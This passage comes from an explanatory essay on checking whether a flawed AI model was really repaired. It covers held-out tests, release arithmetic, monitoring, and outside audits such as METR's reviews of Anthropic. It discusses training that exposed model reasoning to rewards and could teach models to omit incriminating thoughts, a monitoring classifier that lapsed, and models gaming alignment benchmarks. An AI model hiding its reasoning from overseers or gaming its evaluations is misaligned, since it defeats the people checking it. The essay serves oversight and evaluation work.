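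Choosing one check in advance matters as much as choosing the threshold in advance. Suppose the engineers ran five checks, each of which catches 60% of flawed models, and reported only one that the model passed. If the checks' misses were independent, a flawed model would pass at least one check 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

The best check depends on what the original diagnostic tool already uses. The table assumes a common kind of tool, a judging model that scores answers to a fixed set of test inputs.

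| Source of evidence | What it shares with the diagnostic tool | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behavioural inputs | The judge and the description of the flaw, and often the style of the inputs | Low | Cues that nobody included, and tests that the model recognises |
| Direct intervention on the suspected cause | The theory of what causes the flaw | Low to moderate, since people must inspect the edits | Causes that nobody suspected |
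| Internals, such as probes | Often the labels and the example inputs | Moderate, and requires access to activations | Flaws that the chosen inputs do not activate, or that the model represents in a new way |
| Reference model | The test inputs and the measure used to compare models | High, since one retrained model is rarely enough | Flaws that the reference model also has |
| Relearning | The examples of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour | Moderate, including a control that never had the flaw | Knowledge that the fix hid separately, fact by fact |
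| Proof | The written statement of the flaw | High, and often impossible for large models | Anything the statement leaves out |
| Human experts | The description of the flaw, and the transcripts if they read the same ones | High for each case | Rare failures, because people can read few cases |
| Use after release | Little, unless the same judge screens the records | Low for developers, but users bear the cost of failures | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

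The hospital's insertion test belongs in the second row because it relies on the engineers' belief that the problem is how the model handles allergies in the notes. If the real cause is that the system cuts off long notes before the model sees them, the test will reveal this only if some of the 400 sets of notes are long enough to be cut off.

### After the repair

4. Run the original tool as a regression test. The engineers rerun the judge on the original 300 sets of notes, and run it on new notes with both the old and the repaired model. If the judge still finds the flaw, they return to the repair without having used the insertion test, which is why the judge should go first.

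5. Run the second check on the version they intend to release. They should also run it on the unrepaired model, which ought to fail. If the repaired model fails too, they will naturally look at the omissions and adjust the fix. The insertion test is then no longer held out, and the next repair needs another check. It is sensible to have a colleague write a reserve set of notes and phrasings at the start and keep it away from the people doing the repair.

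6. Look for neighbouring forms of the flaw and for side effects. One way to find neighbouring forms is to change one part of the flaw's description at a time. The model may now report drug allergies but omit latex, or name the wrong drug, or miss allergies in a child's notes because the parents described them. Likely side effects include invented allergies and summaries that drop current medication to make room. If the engineers run 20 such tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, even a perfect repair has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. An alarm at this stage calls for a repeat on new notes before anyone changes the model.

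7. Decide whether to release the model, using the estimates in the next subsection.

8. Monitor the model after release. Suppose the model still omits one allergy in 1,000 and summarises 20,000 sets of notes with an allergy each month. That means about 20 omissions a month. If staff notice and report one in ten, the engineers should expect two reports, and about one month in seven will bring none. Monitoring can also break without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary of that company document, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The hospital can guard against this by regularly putting a few deliberately faulty summaries through its monitoring, away from real patients, and confirming that someone catches them.

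### The hospital's decision in numbers

Assume that half of such fixes succeed and that the judge catches only 10% of residual flaws, so its pass leaves the chance of success at 51%, as calculated earlier. Suppose the insertion test passes 95% of properly repaired models and catches 60% of the flawed ones that got past the judge. Of 200 fixes:

| Stage | Successful fixes remaining | Failed fixes remaining | Chance that a remaining model is repaired |
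|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After the judge's pass | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| After the insertion test's pass, if it catches 60% | 90 | 36 | 71% |
| After the insertion test's pass, if it catches only 20% | 90 | 72 | 56% |

The last two rows use the detection rate among flaws that the judge missed, which developers have to estimate from joint misses. The chance that the fix had failed would be 92% after an alarm from the better version of the test and 79% after an alarm from the worse one.

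Whether 71% is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a flawed model and *D* the cost of holding back a sound one. Releasing the model is the better choice if:

$$P(\text{fixed}) > \frac{L}{L + D}$$

If releasing a flawed model is nine times as bad as delaying a sound one, the engineers need to be at least 90% confident that the model is sound, and neither version of the test can make them that confident. If every doctor must also confirm allergies with the patient, releasing a flawed model might be only twice as bad as delaying a sound one. The engineers would then need only 67% confidence, so they could release the model at 71% but not at 56%.

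The 71% is uncertain because it depends on the 60% estimate. If the engineers got that estimate by running the insertion test on 20 failed fixes that the judge had passed, and the test caught 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The chance that the model is repaired could then be between 61% and 84%. That range includes the 67% threshold, so they should try the test on more failed fixes before deciding.

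To reach 90%, the engineers first need to know why the test misses the other 40%. The sample may be too small. A model that omits 1.3% of allergies would exceed the limit of four omissions in 400 sets of notes only 60% of the time. With 2,000 sets and a limit of 15, it would fail about 99% of the time. But if the model overlooks abbreviations such as "PCN" and none of the 40 phrasings includes one, a larger sample will not help. The engineers would then need another check that catches at least 74% of the flaws that both the judge and the insertion test missed.

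They could also look for a better fix. With a kind of fix that succeeds 80% of the time, the same two passes would give 91%, provided its failures were no harder to detect.

### A new examiner or a new method

An outside auditor who reruns the developers' own tool removes a conflict of interest but will still miss whatever the tool misses. A separate team inside the company that builds its own test may catch those errors but still have the conflict of interest. The better choice depends on how good the existing tool is.

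Suppose the developers dismiss half of their alarms. They can do this without being dishonest, because an engineer who finds five omissions when the limit is four can usually argue that one of them doesn't count. If the tool catches 80% of residual flaws, the chance that the fix worked is 62% when the developers report a pass and 83% when an impartial auditor does. With the hospital's judge, which catches 10%, a pass means the chance is about 51% whoever runs it.

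Suppose an internal team runs the insertion test after the judge's pass and also explains away half of its alarms. A reported pass still raises the chance to 60%, more than an impartial rerun of the judge would. An outside auditor with the insertion test would raise it to 71%. So an outside examiner adds most when the tool is already good, and a new method adds most when the existing tool can detect almost none of what remains.

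Some reviewers are new in neither respect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the argument, but its review would be unreliable if it had the kind of misalignment being assessed.

### Training on a check by accident

Whoever runs a held-out check relies on the people who train the model to have kept the check out of training. Redwood Research describes three cases in which Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to training signals, which could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts.

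In the most recent case, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, the exposure seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid it.

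Anthropic disclosed these cases itself, and Redwood credits it for doing so. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview exposure was a technical error. According to a company statement that a reader quotes under the post, the exposure was limited to "three specific sub-domains" of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and technical tasks.

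It is unclear how much harm the exposure did, because a reward function with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it. One Redwood author guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. The author thinks the models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so ordinary training on the answers also shapes the reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. The lapse is more worrying as evidence about process, because the same kind of mistake could compromise a check that a safety case does rely on.

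Redwood, which says it is speculating about what went wrong inside the company, thinks that someone who read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of the examples are faulty, the chance that a random 100 include at least one is:

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

The reader would still have to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. For the error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance of seeing an affected example is at most 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 examples. For checks at that scale, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that the larger error should have taken a few hours to notice, and that a process to catch such errors fairly reliably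 should have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

The hospital's engineers can similarly search their fine-tuning data for the 40 phrasings they reserved for the insertion test. They should replace any phrasing they find, although a match does not prove that the test is spoiled.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews are about risk rather than whether a repair worked, but they show how much an outside reviewer's findings depend on the available evidence.

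In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the sample size and wording of an internal survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. Using a different method mattered as much here as using a different examiner, because without it METR would have had only a weak argument to judge.

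The next review drew on less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument, but they cannot detect a flaw that left no trace in the company's evidence.

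Anthropic then widened access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said that evaluators need both expertise and independence, and that independence rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

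In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR could do this from the underlying figures without running a new test.

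Some of METR's evidence still relied on the company's own metric. Bot Mutiny reports that METR measured recent progress with Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities and found that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The estimate changed with the data even though METR ran both analyses.

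Outsiders can check little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of gap exists.

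Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's criticisms in May and November suggest that these ties do not prevent adverse findings, but METR still works at Anthropic with the company's permission. A stricter examiner would not help much either if it used the same index and the same internal report.

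### What the audit rules require

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company has promised to set up a safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

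Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The published commitments under the accord call for a different examiner but not a different method. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reruns its existing tests. Illinois's independent audit requirement does not by itself rule this out either. Anthropic's criteria come closest to addressing method, because the expertise they call for includes knowing how evaluations can go wrong. An auditor with that knowledge should notice a shared blind spot, but still needs the time, access and freedom to build another test.

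Regulators would find it hard to prescribe a verification plan. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. Companies do not make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

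The task is easier when the repair is for a known flaw, and a contract could ask for more than a name and a date. The company could give the auditor a description of the flaw and a list of what its own tool depends on. The auditor would then run at least one check that relies on different evidence, and report how many planted flaws the check caught that the company's tool had missed. The company would not see that check until the model was final.

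If an annual audit reports a failure in enough detail for the company to repair it, the company can use the auditor's test to make the fix. By the next year, that test is one of the company's diagnostic tools, so the auditor needs a new one that the company has not seen.
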